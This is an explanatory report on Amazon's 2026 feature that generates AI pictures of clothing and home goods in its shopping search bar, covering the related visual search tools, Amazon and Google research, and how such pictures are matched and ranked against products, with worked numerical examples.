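# Amazon's AI-generated images in shopping search

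## What Amazon launched in June 2026

On June 3, 2026, Amazon added an image generator to the search bar of its US shopping app. As a shopper types a description of something to wear or furnish a room with, an AI model generates pictures of it, and the app shows them below the bar, where suggested search terms usually appear. The exact shirt or couch in a picture isn't for sale, though something similar may well be. Tapping the picture starts a search for real products that look like it.

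Mihir Bhanot, Amazon's director of search, presented the feature in a company blog post, listing it first among eight visual search tools. The trade site PPC Land pointed out in *Amazon's fake product images in search* (2026) that Amazon's earlier visual tools had found or narrowed down real products, whereas this one produces a picture of something that has never existed.

### What the shopper sees

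In the post, Amazon gave two examples of the customer it had in mind. One wants a shirt with a draped collar but can't think of the term "cowl neck". The other wants a couch with woven side panels but doesn't know the word "rattan". "Shirt with a draped collar" is a good description, but the seller may not have used those words in the listing's title, so a search that relies on matching words can miss the shirt.

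With the new feature, a shopper types a plain description, and pictures appear under the search bar and change with each added word. Fox News' *New Amazon AI search turns words into shoppable images* starts with the example "blue chair", a search that could bring up thousands of products. "Blue velvet accent chair with gold legs" is more specific, and adding "curved back" or "tufted seat" can change the picture again. Amazon did not say in its post how many words trigger the generator or how many pictures appear at once.

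When the shopper taps a picture that looks about right, the app shows similar-looking products in ordinary Amazon listings, with real photos, prices and reviews. These products may match the picture closely or only loosely. Fox News advised readers to treat the picture as a sketch and to check the dimensions and materials on the listing before buying.

Two days after the launch, a member of Amazon's shopping PR team contacted the technology site Android Central to explain the feature, and the site added the explanation to its story, *Amazon clears the air about its AI-generated images*. According to Amazon, the app labels the pictures with the words "AI image" beneath the search bar, and another line invites shoppers to "Find products that look like these AI images". The company described the pictures as "visual representations of the keywords customers are typing". In its example, typing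 only "rug" gives very basic results, while adding "round" and "blue and cream" gives the generator details to use.

PPC Land had written the day before that the labelling would not make it unmistakable to a casual user mid-search that the pictures were AI-generated. The two accounts can both be true, since a shopper can overlook a label that is on the screen.

At launch, the feature covered clothing and home goods for US customers using the app on iPhones and Android phones. Amazon promised more categories "over time" without naming them or giving dates. It wrote that customers could try the feature that day, but described it as "rolling out" in a footnote to the same post, so some shoppers probably got it later than others. Amazon said the feature works best where visual details matter most, which explains the choice of categories. Shoppers can learn a lot about a dress or a lampshade from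 a picture, but very little about a charging cable, for which they need to know the plug and the wattage.

### Eight items, two of them new

Amazon's June post lists eight features: AI-generated search images; "Shop by style" collages of outfits; Lens Live, which recognises products through the phone's camera; Visual Suggestions, which are picture filters for broad searches; the option to add words to a photo; an iPhone lock-screen widget that opens the camera search; a "More like this" button on products in the results; and Circle to Search, for selecting one object in an image.

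Amazon accurately called the June post a roundup of features and enhancements, though this is easy to overlook because the post opens with such a novel feature. *5 new visual search features*, an Amazon news release from October 2024, had already included four of the eight: Visual Suggestions, words added to a photo, "More like this" and Circle to Search. It even used the same examples, including the flannel shirt and the beige three-seat sofa. Lens Live dates from 2025, and the June post presented it with Amazon's current shopping assistant built in. Amazon had also listed the lock-screen widget in a guide to the app before June. PPC Land described "More like this" as a new shortcut and Circle to Search as newly available, but both were in the 2024 release.

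The remaining two features, the generated search images and "Shop by style", are the ones that Retail Dive, a trade publication, treated as debuts in its June 8 report. "Shop by style" appears later in the search than the generated images. Someone who has already searched for "women's silk shirt" sees AI-made collages among the results, with names such as "Urban luxe" and "Soft elegance", and tapping one opens a page of items to buy.

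Shoppers could most easily confuse the new feature with Visual Suggestions, which also shows pictures under the search bar as they type. The pictures in Visual Suggestions act as filters. Someone who types "flannel shirt" picks the image closest to what they want, and the app narrows the flannel shirts on sale to that kind. The new feature generates a picture to search with before the shopper has seen any products.

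### Terms that the rest depends on

*Search suggestions* are the words or pictures that an app shows under the search bar while the user is typing. The familiar kind completes the text. For example, a shopper who has typed "flannel shirt women" in Amazon's app may see "plus size", "lightweight" and "oversized". Suggestions have some influence on what people look at, because they appear before any results and users can tap one instead of typing more. Generated search images appear in this spot.

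*Visual search* means finding products by how they look, with a picture as the query. The picture is normally a photo. For example, a shopper who sees a lamp in a café can photograph it to find similar lamps. Amazon offers this through a tool called Amazon Lens, and in its 2024 release it reported that visual searches worldwide had grown 70% in a year, but did not give the starting number. A shopper who has only an idea of a lamp has nothing to photograph. Amazon's generator creates a picture for them, so they can start a visual search by typing.

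A shopper faces a *vocabulary gap* when they can picture a product but don't know the words that would find it. The payments and commerce site PYMNTS focused on this gap in its report on the launch, *Amazon Adds AI Image Search to Its Shopping App*, and interpreted all of Amazon's visual tools as ways to address different versions of it. The problem arises easily with clothes and furniture, because most customers never learn the trade terms for collars, weaves and chair legs. It hardly affects someone who searches by brand and model number.

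A *text-to-image model* is an AI model that produces a picture from a written description. Developers train such models on large numbers of images paired with text, and the model learns which words tend to go with which shapes, colours and textures. It then composes a new picture instead of retrieving an existing one, so it can show a couch with woven side panels to someone who never typed "rattan". The couch may not exist, because the basic method does not limit pictures to products in stock. Amazon did not name the model behind the feature in its June post.

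Search systems compare pictures by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar things get similar numbers. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each list held only two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how woven a piece of furniture looks and one for how curved it is. A rattan armchair might get (0.9, 0.7), a straight wicker bench (0.8, 0.2) and a square leather chair (0.1, 0.1). If a shopper taps a generated picture whose numbers are (0.8, 0.6), the straight-line distance from it is about 0.14 to the armchair, 0.40 to the bench and 0.86 to the leather chair. The armchair is closest, so it comes first in the results. It is the *product match*, the real product that the search returns as most similar to the query picture.

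Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and usually no single number has a meaning as clear as "woven". Text can have an embedding too. If a system places words and pictures in the same arrangement, it can measure how close a typed phrase is to a product photo without needing a picture from the shopper.

### Alexa had just moved into the same search bar

Amazon launched the image generator three weeks after a larger change to its search. On May 13, 2026, the company replaced Rufus, the AI shopping assistant it had launched in 2024, with Alexa for Shopping, which combines Rufus with Alexa+, the AI version of Amazon's voice assistant. More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of conversational shopping, told Axios (*Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026).

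The important change for search is that Alexa for Shopping answers in the main search bar by default, whereas users had to click a blue and orange icon to reach Rufus. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) described this as AI coming to some of the most valuable real estate in retail. If the software detects that a shopper has typed a question, the assistant can reply. Amazon gave examples that keyword search would not handle well, such as "Compare Kindles" and "When did I last order AA batteries?" The assistant also puts AI-written overviews of a product category at the top of some search results.

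By early June, shoppers could use the same search box to type keywords as before, ask a question and get a written answer, or describe how something looks and get pictures. The last two options let people use everyday language instead of guessing the seller's terms. Asking a question suits shoppers who can say what they need the product for, while pictures help those who would recognize it when they saw it.

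### Since the launch

Nearly all of what Amazon has reported about its shopping search since June concerns its assistant, Alexa for Shopping. In its second-quarter results, published on July 30, Amazon (2026) wrote that the assistant's active users had nearly doubled in a year and that interactions had grown more than fivefold. US customers who use it spend on average over 40% more per order than those who don't. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said on the earnings call that more than 350 million shoppers had used the assistant over the past 12 months (Retail Dive, 2026).

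Alexa for Shopping was less than three months old at the time, so the assistant was Rufus for most of those 12 months. The 40% figure compares shoppers who chose to use the assistant with shoppers who didn't, and someone about to buy a dishwasher has more reason to ask questions than someone reordering soap. The figures are also about the assistant, not generated search images. The long list of highlights in the July results includes warehouse robots and basketball audiences but doesn't mention those images.

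Amazon Lens, which lets customers search by photo, has expanded to 10 more countries, for a total of 21, according to eCommerceNews Australia. In September Amazon opened a test version of its shopping assistant to some customers in the United Arab Emirates, and presented it as a tool for research, comparison and recommendations. On October 29 Tom's Guide's *Amazon just added 100+ new ways to use Alexa for Shopping* covered many new uses for the assistant. On November 6 Amazon began letting some US customers shop by text message, using a service that can fill a cart from a photo of a recipe and complete the purchase, according to Dani James's *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature* (2026).

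There are no known reports from July to early December 2026 that Amazon expanded the image generator beyond clothing and home goods or outside the United States, or that it withdrew the feature. Amazon may have added categories without announcing them, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the feature has not changed.

In June, PPC Land expected conversion data (how many shoppers go on to buy) to show whether Amazon would have to rethink the design. Six months later, no such data has surfaced, nor has any count of how many people tap the pictures.

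## How a typed description becomes a picture and then a list of products

Amazon researchers were already generating pictures from search words six years before the launch. *ReStGAN* (Surya, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that generates a new picture each time a shopper adds to a search. In one example, a shopper searches for black women's pants, then adds "petite" and then "capri". Each new picture should still show black women's pants, but with a shorter leg.

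Amazon Science's *Converting text to images for product discovery* describes an earlier, more limited use of the picture. It would help the shopper reword a text search until the search reliably found the right product, so the words were still the query. In the 2026 app, the shopper taps the picture and it becomes the query, so the software also has to find real products that match a picture of something that doesn't exist.

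### ReStGAN, the 2020 prototype

ReStGAN is a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them apart from real photos. The generator improves by learning from the discriminator's errors and successes.

The researchers started from StackGAN, an existing text-to-image GAN. It works in two stages because making a large, detailed picture directly from text is much harder. The first generator makes a small, rough picture with the basic outline and colour, and the second enlarges it and adds texture, style details and finer shades.

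StackGAN takes the whole description at once. If a shopper types "black women's pants" and then adds "petite", it may draw two unrelated garments. Surya and colleagues therefore put an LSTM (long short-term memory) network in front of the first generator. It processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. When the shopper then adds "capri", the LSTM combines it with the summary of the earlier phrases, and the generator works from the result, so the pants stay black and petite while the leg gets shorter.

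The generator also receives random numbers, so the same words can produce different garments. In Surya and colleagues' *Supplementary material-ReStGAN* (2020), "stretch pants" produced both medical scrubs and yoga pants. Both fit the description, which is a good reason to show a shopper more than one picture.

Ordinary word embeddings place colour names near each other because people use them in similar sentences, so the numbers for "black" and "white" can be close even though the colours look nothing alike. The researchers instead used a colour system called LAB, in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to a person. They converted the catalogue's colour tags to LAB, grouped similar colours into clusters, and trained a classifier to assign each product photo to a cluster. The generator received this colour information separately from the rest of the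 text. The classifier also corrected the colour of some products that were mistagged in the catalogue.

The training set had 32,967 pictures: 15,372 of pants, 12,350 of shorts and 5,245 of jeans. The researchers removed photos that showed faces, since GANs had trouble with faces, and standardised the rest. They had no records of real shoppers adding words one at a time, so they simulated these searches by cutting product descriptions into short phrases.

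Two metrics measured the results. The *inception score* is high when a classifier assigns each generated picture to a class with high confidence and the pictures together cover many classes. The *Fréchet inception distance* compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photos, and a lower distance is better.

| System | Inception score, colour | Inception score, type | Inception score, gender | Fréchet distance |
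|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain StackGAN | 4.52 | 1.89 | 1.76 | 129.49 |
| Best StackGAN version on each measure | 4.82 | 1.99 | 1.76 | 99.39 |
| ReStGAN | 9.65 | 2.43 | 2.23 | 18.71 |

Compared with the best StackGAN version, ReStGAN's inception scores were 22% higher for type of garment, 27% higher for gender and 100% higher for colour, and its Fréchet distance was 81% lower. The paper's introduction gives larger figures, such as 113% for colour, because it compares ReStGAN with plain StackGAN. The 22% gain is better than it sounds because, with three types of garment, the score can only run from 1 to 3. The best StackGAN version scored about halfway up that range, and ReStGAN scored about 70% of the way up.

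The doubled colour score is weaker evidence for the colour model than Amazon Science took it to be. In the paper's own comparisons, adding only the colour model to StackGAN slightly lowered the colour score, from 4.52 to 4.25. Most of the gain must have come from the LSTM, or from the LSTM and the colour model working together. An inception score also doesn't measure whether a picture matches the text, so a system that drew vivid pants but swapped red and black could still score well. The paper's sample pictures are better evidence, because their colours match the words more closely when StackGAN has the colour model.

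ReStGAN did worse as descriptions got longer, with its Fréchet distance rising from 17.70 at the first phrase to 25.57 from the fourth phrase on. Surya and colleagues attributed the rise to the descriptions becoming more specific, and found a similar shift in real photos of products with long descriptions.

The big limitation is that ReStGAN only generated pants, jeans and shorts, which all have roughly the same outline. The researchers also didn't use the pictures to search for products or show them to shoppers. The paper is good evidence that a model can update a picture of trousers as the description gets longer, but it doesn't show whether the picture helps people buy them.

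### Google offered it first

Google connected image generation to product search in 2023. *New ways generative AI can help you find holiday gifts* (Black, 2023) announced a "Generate images" button for clothing searches. Someone looking for a "colorful patterned puffer jacket" could tap it to see realistic pictures of such jackets, then change "patterned" to "metallic" to get a new set. After choosing a picture, they could scroll down to similar products from Google's more than 35 billion listings. Starting that December, the button was available to US phone users who had signed up for an experimental version of Google Search.

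Google noticed that 20% of clothing searches were five words or longer, which suggests that many people had something specific in mind. They don't all describe clothes the same way. Google pointed out in a later guide to its shopping tools that one person may call a garment "boxy" and another "oversized".

In March 2025 Google opened the feature, by then called "vision match", to all mobile users in the US. Rincon (2025) explained in *Use AI to find exactly the right clothes, try on makeup* that shoppers would find it by scrolling to the prompt "Can't find it? Create it". Rincon also cited a Google-commissioned survey of 2,003 people in which more than half of shoppers had struggled to find a piece of clothing they could picture.

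The version closest to Amazon's was the one Google planned for AI Mode, its conversational search. In July, Buckley (2025) wrote in *Try on styles with AI, jump on great prices and more* that vision match would come to AI Mode in the US that fall and would cover rooms as well as outfits. A shopper could ask for bedroom ideas or a green flowy dress for a garden party, and Google would generate a range of pictures and look for matches among 50 billion products.

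What Google delivered is less clear. On September 30, Stein and Rincon (2025) announced AI Mode's new visual results in *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*. They described pictures, each with a link, and real product listings, but didn't mention generated pictures. AI Mode did get a general "Create image" tool, according to Google's *How to edit images with Nano Banana in Search*, but it isn't specific to shopping.

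Google's 2023 and March 2025 versions both generated pictures only when the shopper asked, whereas Amazon shows them automatically while the shopper is still typing. This makes the engineering harder, because Amazon's software has to work out which searches would benefit from pictures and finish generating them before the shopper moves on.

### What Amazon was hiring people to build

The most detailed public description of the technology comes from a job advertisement. Amazon's *Applied Scientist II, Visual Search Science*, which several job boards have reposted, was for a position in Palo Alto, California. The team's search tool lets customers describe a product, see AI-generated images and tap them to find matching products. The ad doesn't name the June feature, but its description matches it. The ad called the tool "first-of-its-kind", which seems inconsistent with Google's button from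 2023 unless the phrase refers to pictures that appear during typing.

The job ad lists work on fast image generation, classifiers that detect whether a search is visual, safety filters before and after generation, and matching the pictures to a catalogue of billions of products. These are most of the parts such a search needs. But a job ad describes what a company wants to build, so some of these parts may not have been in the app in June, or may never be added. The stages below are based on the ad and, where it doesn't name a part, on common practice in image search.

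The example throughout is the round blue and cream rug that Amazon's PR team described to Android Central.

### Is this a search for pictures?

Before drawing anything, the software has to estimate whether a picture would help. A picture would clearly help with "round blue and cream rug". It probably wouldn't help with "rug pad 8x10", since rug pads look much alike and the buyer mostly cares about the size. "Rug" alone is a borderline case. The ad calls this step "visual intent detection" and specifies classifiers that use large language models.

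Amazon researchers have worked on a related problem with voice assistants. In *Image-Seeking Intent Prediction for Cross-Device Product Search*, Hendriksen, Vakulenko and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when someone who asks a smart speaker about a product would want to see it on a screen. They used about 900,000 spoken requests from 2022. Nobody had labelled which requests called for pictures, so the researchers treated opening the image gallery as a sign that the person wanted them. People opened it after 20% of requests.

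Using only the words of the request, the model predicted whether a person would open the gallery with a precision of about 78% and a recall of about 65%. Precision is the share of predicted openings that happened, and recall is the share of actual openings that the model predicted. If 200 of 1,000 requests led to an opened gallery, the model would correctly predict about 130 of those openings and miss about 70. It would also predict about 37 openings that didn't happen. Adding product information to the words raised precision by less than one percentage point.

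Amazon's search bar may do better or worse than this, because the language models in that study are small by current standards and typed searches differ from spoken ones. Amazon still faces the same trade-off, since a stricter classifier produces fewer useless pictures but misses more searches where a picture would have helped.

The software also has to interpret the words. "Cream" is a colour in a search for rugs and a product in a search for skincare. "Blue and cream" most likely means both colours in one rug, not some blue rugs and some cream ones.

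If this stage wrongly left out the pictures, shoppers would hardly notice, because they'd see ordinary text suggestions and have no reason to think that pictures had been an option. The opposite error is visible but mild. Someone searching for a rug pad would see a row of pointless pictures, and Amazon would still have paid for the computing.

### Filtering requests

Some people will type things into an open text box just to see what the image generator draws, and Amazon shows the results under its own name. So the software needs to block some requests before they reach the generator.

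A list of banned words is the simplest filter, but people get around it with misspellings and euphemisms. The ad mentions "embedding-space classifiers", which filter by meaning instead. They turn each request into an embedding and check whether it falls in the same region as known bad requests. A reworded request often lands near the original even if the two share no words. The ad also mentions "adversarial data engines". Judging by the name, these generate large numbers of tricky requests so that the team can find holes in the filter and train it to close them.

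The rug description passes the filter easily. Clothing is harder to filter because swimwear and underwear are ordinary products, and shoppers need to be able to search for them without the generator producing sexual images. If the filter is too strict, the pictures don't appear, and the shopper can't distinguish this from a search that the software classified as not visual. If it's too loose, shoppers see images that should have been blocked, and the press may well report it.

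### Drawing the rug in time

The ad refers to *diffusion models*, the type of text-to-image model that largely replaced GANs. A diffusion model starts with random noise, like the static on an old television. Guided by the text, it removes a little of the noise at a time until a clean picture is left. Developers train the model by adding noise to real pictures and having it learn to reverse the process.

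The repetition makes diffusion slow. A GAN makes a picture in one pass through its network, while a standard diffusion model might need dozens. Someone who types 40 words a minute on a phone finishes a word every second and a half, and a picture of a "round rug" is of little use if it appears after they've typed "blue and cream".

Developers can speed this up by training a model to do the job in a few large steps instead of many small ones. They can also shrink the model by removing the parts that contribute least. This is called pruning, and the ad requires experience with it. Small pictures take less computation, and a picture under a search bar doesn't need to be large. The app can also wait for a short pause in typing before it requests a picture.

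Generating a picture in fewer steps is faster but usually lowers its quality. The model is more likely to drop a detail or attach it to the wrong object, so a shopper who asked for a cream rug on a blue floor might see a blue rug on a cream floor. This kind of error is the easiest in the process to catch, because the shopper can compare the picture with what they asked for. They can then add a word, pick another picture or ignore the pictures.

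Details that the shopper didn't ask for are harder to deal with. The words "round blue and cream rug" don't specify the pattern, border or thickness, but a picture has to show all three. Suppose the model draws a star-shaped medallion in the middle and a braided edge, and the shopper likes the medallion and taps the picture. If no seller has such a rug, the shopper will be disappointed two screens later, in the product results, because of a detail the model added.

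One way to reduce this problem is what the ad calls "retrieval-conditioned generation". The system first finds real products that fit the words, then gives them to the image model as guidance. The picture would be new but would stay close to what sellers offer. The ad lists this as one of several areas in which a candidate might have expertise, so it's only a hint about the team's interests.

Each new picture also has to stay consistent with the last. When the shopper adds "blue and cream", the picture should show the same round rug in new colours. ReStGAN's LSTM handled this for trousers. With a diffusion model, a common method is to start from the same random noise each time, which tends to keep the composition similar. Amazon hasn't explained how it keeps its pictures consistent.

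### Checking the picture

A harmless request can still produce a bad picture, so there is a second check after generation, which the ad calls "post-generation content moderation". A classifier looks for nudity, violence and other unwanted content. The same step could also test whether the picture fits the request by comparing their embeddings and rejecting the picture if they are too far apart. This might catch a picture that shows the rug as rectangular.

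Amazon Science's *AWS VP of AI and data on computer vision research at Amazon* describes an Amazon image generator for advertisers whose developers included human review to ensure good, appropriate pictures. Advertisers can wait for that review, but when the app generates pictures live as a shopper types, nobody can review them in time. The check has to be automatic, and it has to fit into the second or so available, most of which the generator already uses.

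If the check wrongly rejects a picture, the shopper sees fewer pictures or waits longer for a replacement. If it wrongly accepts one, the shopper sees the faulty picture and has to spot the problem.

### From one picture to the nearest rugs

Once the shopper taps the rug, the product search starts, relying mainly on the picture rather than the typed words. An image model called an encoder turns the picture into an embedding. In a typical system, the same encoder has already processed the catalogue photos, so their embeddings are ready for comparison.

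The usual measure of how similar two embeddings are is *cosine similarity*. If *q* is the list of numbers for the tapped picture and *p* is the list for a product photo, then:

$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = \frac{q_1p_1 + q_2p_2 + \dots + q_np_n}{\sqrt{q_1^2 + q_2^2 + \dots + q_n^2}\;\sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2}}$$

Cosine similarity treats each list of numbers as an arrow from the origin and compares only the arrows' directions. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the total by the length of each arrow. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a system first scales all the arrows to the same length, cosine similarity and straight-line distance put the products in the same order.

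Here is the rug with invented numbers. Each embedding has only two, one for how round the rug looks and one for how blue and cream it looks. The generated picture is (0.9, 0.8). The catalogue has three rugs:

- a round navy and ivory rug, (0.9, 0.6)
- a round grey rug, (0.9, 0.1)
- a rectangular blue and cream rug, (0.1, 0.9)

For the navy and ivory rug, the top of the formula is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.29. The lengths are about 1.204 and 1.082, which multiply to about 1.30, so the similarity is 1.29 / 1.30, or about 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.82 for the grey rug and 0.74 for the rectangular one.

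A search by picture puts the navy and ivory rug first, while a search that only matched words could have missed it because its seller never wrote "blue" or "cream". But a picture doesn't show which of its features the shopper cares about. The grey rug scores higher than the rectangular one, although many shoppers would give up the round shape before they gave up the colours.

Real encoders may also match pictures on features other than the product. A generated rug usually appears in a generated room, and the embedding covers the whole picture unless the software crops it. If the rug is on a pale wooden floor next to a potted plant, the search may favour rugs that sellers photographed in similar settings. Generated pictures also tend to look polished, which could pull the results towards listings with studio photos. In both cases the results would resemble the picture without including the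 right rug, and the shopper would find it hard to say what went wrong.

The size of the catalogue causes a different kind of error. Comparing one picture with a billion products, at 500 numbers each, takes 500 billion multiplications for a single tap. Large systems avoid this with *approximate nearest-neighbour search*. They sort the product embeddings into groups of similar items in advance and compare the query only with the most promising groups. This is far faster, but occasionally the best match is in a group that the search skipped, so the shopper sees several decent rugs but not the best one.

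A shopper who sees poor results can't tell whether the search missed the right rug or no seller has it. Amazon can find out by taking a sample of pictures and having people check the catalogue for what the search should have found. The ad includes this kind of work, with evaluations that combine automated metrics and human judgment, but Amazon hasn't published any results from these evaluations.

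### Putting the rugs in order

The nearest-neighbour search produces a list of candidates, perhaps a few hundred, and a ranking step puts them in the order that the shopper sees. The ad calls these two parts "recall and ranking relevance". Online shops generally rank products by resemblance and other factors, such as availability, popularity, price and delivery time.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that similarity to the picture makes up 70% of the final score and a combined mark for popularity and fast delivery makes up the other 30%.

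| Rug | Similarity to the picture | Popularity and delivery | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, grey | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Round, navy and ivory | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Rectangular, blue and cream | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

The grey rug now ranks first, although the shopper typed "blue and cream" and tapped a blue and cream picture. Every earlier stage worked, but the ranking gives too much weight to the rug's popularity. A shopper would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the AI can't tell grey from blue.

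If the system keeps the typed words after the tap, it could easily correct colour mismatches by lowering the score of any rug whose listing or photo doesn't fit "blue and cream". Amazon described the tap as a way to shop for "visually similar products", which doesn't make clear whether the search still uses the words. If the app drops them, the colours affect the results only as far as the encoder captured them.

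### What Amazon has not disclosed

Amazon hasn't named the model that generates the pictures. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* describes an Amazon image model for business customers, but there is no public evidence that the shopping app uses it. The company also hasn't published how long a picture takes to generate, which encoder turns it into numbers, or what affects the ranking besides similarity. Sponsorship may be a factor, since sponsored products bring in money and appear throughout Amazon's ordinary search results.

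Amazon did not say in its announcement whether it stores and reuses the pictures. Huge numbers of people must type "rug" or "blue rug", so drawing a new picture for each of them would be wasteful. If Amazon keeps pictures for common phrases, it can show them at once, have people check them before shoppers see them, and have the product matches ready before anyone taps. Each search would also cost less.

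Amazon wrote that the pictures are generated "in real time", and the job ad refers to systems that run on graphics chips and serve "real-time traffic". Both phrases suggest live generation, but the app could still retrieve a stored picture for "rug" and draw a new one for "round blue and cream rug", which would be the sensible way to build it. Rare descriptions would then get the least checking and the longest wait, and those are the searches where the shopper is most likely not to know the right word.

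## Searching with a camera, a photo or a circled object

A shopper who has seen a lamp they like can photograph it instead of using a generated picture. Several tools in Amazon's June 2026 announcement are for that shopper. The table gives the earliest known Amazon post for every tool in the announcement except the image generator.

| Tool | Earliest Amazon post | Change in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
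| Photo-plus-text search (adding words to a photo) | September 2023 | None announced |
| Visual Suggestions | October 2024 | None announced |
| "More like this" | October 2024 | None announced |
| Circle to Search | October 2024 | None announced |
| Lock-screen widget | March 2025 | None announced |
| Lens Live | September 2025 | Captions, and Alexa in place of Rufus |
| "Shop by style" | June 2026 | The whole tool |

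The October 2024 post covered features from "recent months", so some may have reached the app earlier that year. Photo-plus-text search is older. PetaPixel covered Amazon's announcement of it in *Amazon Now Lets You Search for Products Seen in Photos* (2023). The widget appears in Amazon's guide to Lens, which dates from March 2025 according to ETCentric's *Amazon's Lens Live Brings Real-Time AI Shopping to Mobile* (2025). But PPC Land (2026) described the widget as new in June.

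### Lens Live

In 2023 Amazon's photo search needed a still image, while Google Lens could already use a live camera feed, according to AR Insider's *What's Amazon's Visual Search Play?* (2023). Amazon added live camera search on September 2, 2025, when it launched Lens Live for tens of millions of US customers. Lens Live started on iPhones, according to PPC Land's *Amazon launches Lens Live with real-time scanning and AI assistant integration* (2025), and Android followed.

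When a shopper opens the camera in the Amazon app and points it at a room, the app immediately starts scanning and shows the closest matches in a swipeable row at the bottom of the screen. The shopper can tap an object to make the app focus on it. They can also tap a plus sign to add a product to the cart or a heart to save it to a wish list, without leaving the camera.

Amazon has disclosed more about how camera search works than about how the image generator works. A small object-detection model on the phone picks out the main objects as the camera moves. An embedding model then compares the camera image with billions of Amazon products, using the same kind of nearest-picture matching as a search from a generated image.

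Running the detector on the phone makes sense because the phone then doesn't have to send every frame to Amazon's servers. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,800 a minute, and most of them show the same object from nearly the same angle. The phone can send a picture only when it detects something worth searching for. Amazon hasn't said how often the phone sends one.

Matching is difficult because a customer may photograph a lamp in a dim, cluttered room, while the catalogue shows it on a white background. In *Bringing Multimodality to Amazon Visual Search System*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained only on pairs of pictures often matched the background or a small pattern instead of the object, so zebra-print pants could bring up a zebra-print mouse pad.

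To address this, the researchers also trained the model on product titles. A mouse pad's title normally includes the words "mouse pad", so the model learns to distinguish it from pants with identical stripes. They tested this on about a million products by measuring *Hits@10* (called recall@10 in the paper), the share of searches in which the wanted item is among the first ten results. A model trained on pictures alone scored 31%, and a similar one trained with titles scored 35%. The best version reached 79%, but it was much larger, had learned from shoppers' search phrases, and compared each photo with the products' titles as well as their pictures.

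The test set held less than 1% of the products in Amazon's live index, so a real search involves far more similar items that could be mistaken for the right one. In live tests, the click-through rate rose by 4.95% with the title-trained model and by a further 1.13% with its successor. These are relative increases, so if shoppers had clicked on 20 of every 100 results before, they would click on about 21 afterwards.

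Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the system sometimes ranked approximate matches above exact ones, which would annoy shoppers who wanted the item they had photographed. Amazon hasn't said whether Lens Live uses this model or a later one.

In June 2026, Amazon presented Lens Live with Alexa for Shopping built in. The shopper sees short product summaries and suggested questions, and can tap "Ask about this" to ask a question such as "How do I remove this coffee stain from my rug?" Lens Live had already offered summaries and answers since its launch through Rufus, which Amazon renamed Alexa for Shopping in May. Amazon's example question in 2025 was whether a sofa would fit through a 30-inch doorway.

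The captions seem to be new. When the camera can't identify an item, the app describes the scene to give the shopper a starting point. This is roughly the reverse of the image generator, which turns words into a picture. A caption could help with the vocabulary gap if it contains the term the shopper was missing. But the app has already failed to identify these items, so the captions may often be too general to help. Amazon gave no sample caption.

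### Circling one object

Circle to Search lets shoppers choose which object to search for when a photo shows several. For example, a shopper can upload to Amazon Lens a photo of a living room with a sofa, a rug and a lamp, then draw a circle around the lamp. They can then resize the selection box or move it to another object.

Cropping changes the results because an embedding describes the whole picture that goes into the encoder. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much the picture looks like a lamp and one for how much it looks like a sofa. With invented values, the full photo might be (0.3, 0.9), since the sofa takes up most of it, and the cropped photo (0.9, 0.1). The catalogue contains a lamp at (0.95, 0.05) and a sofa at (0.1, 0.95). These are the cosine similarities:

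| Query picture | Similarity to the lamp | Similarity to the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Full photo | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Cropped to the lamp | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Both searches work correctly, but the full photo finds sofas and the cropped one finds lamps.

Cropping also gives the encoder more detail. Encoders usually shrink every picture to a small fixed size, which in Amazon's 2024 system was 224 by 224 pixels. If the lamp takes up a fifth of the photo's width and height, it shrinks to about 45 by 45 pixels, and the pattern on its shade may disappear. After cropping, the lamp can fill the full 224 by 224 pixels if the original photo was sharp enough.

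A tight crop can also remove useful information. If it cuts out the table next to a lamp, it is harder to tell whether the lamp is 30 centimetres tall or 150.

Selecting part of an image to search is an older idea than either company's circle feature. *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (2018) describes a box that users could adjust on an image, and Bing repeated the search each time they changed it. Bing also marked objects it detected, so users could click on one instead of drawing a box.

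Google's Circle to Search came out in January 2024. It works on whatever is on an Android phone's screen and searches the web, so someone can circle a jacket in a video without leaving the video app. With Amazon's tool, they would have to upload a screenshot, and would only get products from Amazon's store. Google's tool can also search for several objects at once, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, so circling a whole outfit brings up results for each piece. In Amazon's description of its tool, the shopper moves the box from one item to the next.

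### "Like this, but in white"

In *photo-plus-text search*, the shopper submits a picture and describes a change in words. Amazon's example is a photo of a beige three-seat sofa with the words "like this, but in white". The search should keep everything about the sofa except its colour.

The simplest method is to add the two embeddings together. Amazon's 2024 system used this formula:

$$\text{query} = w \times \text{photo} + (1 - w) \times \text{text}$$

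Here *w* is the weight of the photo, between 0 and 1. The system then looks for products near the combined query.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is a poor way to change a colour. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, which measure how much something looks like this sofa, how beige it is and how white it is. The photo is (0.9, 0.9, 0) and the text "white" is (0, 0, 0.9). With equal weights, the query is the average of the two, (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), which is equally beige and white.

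| Product | Embedding | Similarity, photo weight 50% | Similarity, photo weight 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sofa in beige | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| The same sofa in white | (0.9, 0, 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| A sofa with beige and white stripes | (0.9, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| A white lamp | (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.58 | 0.94 |

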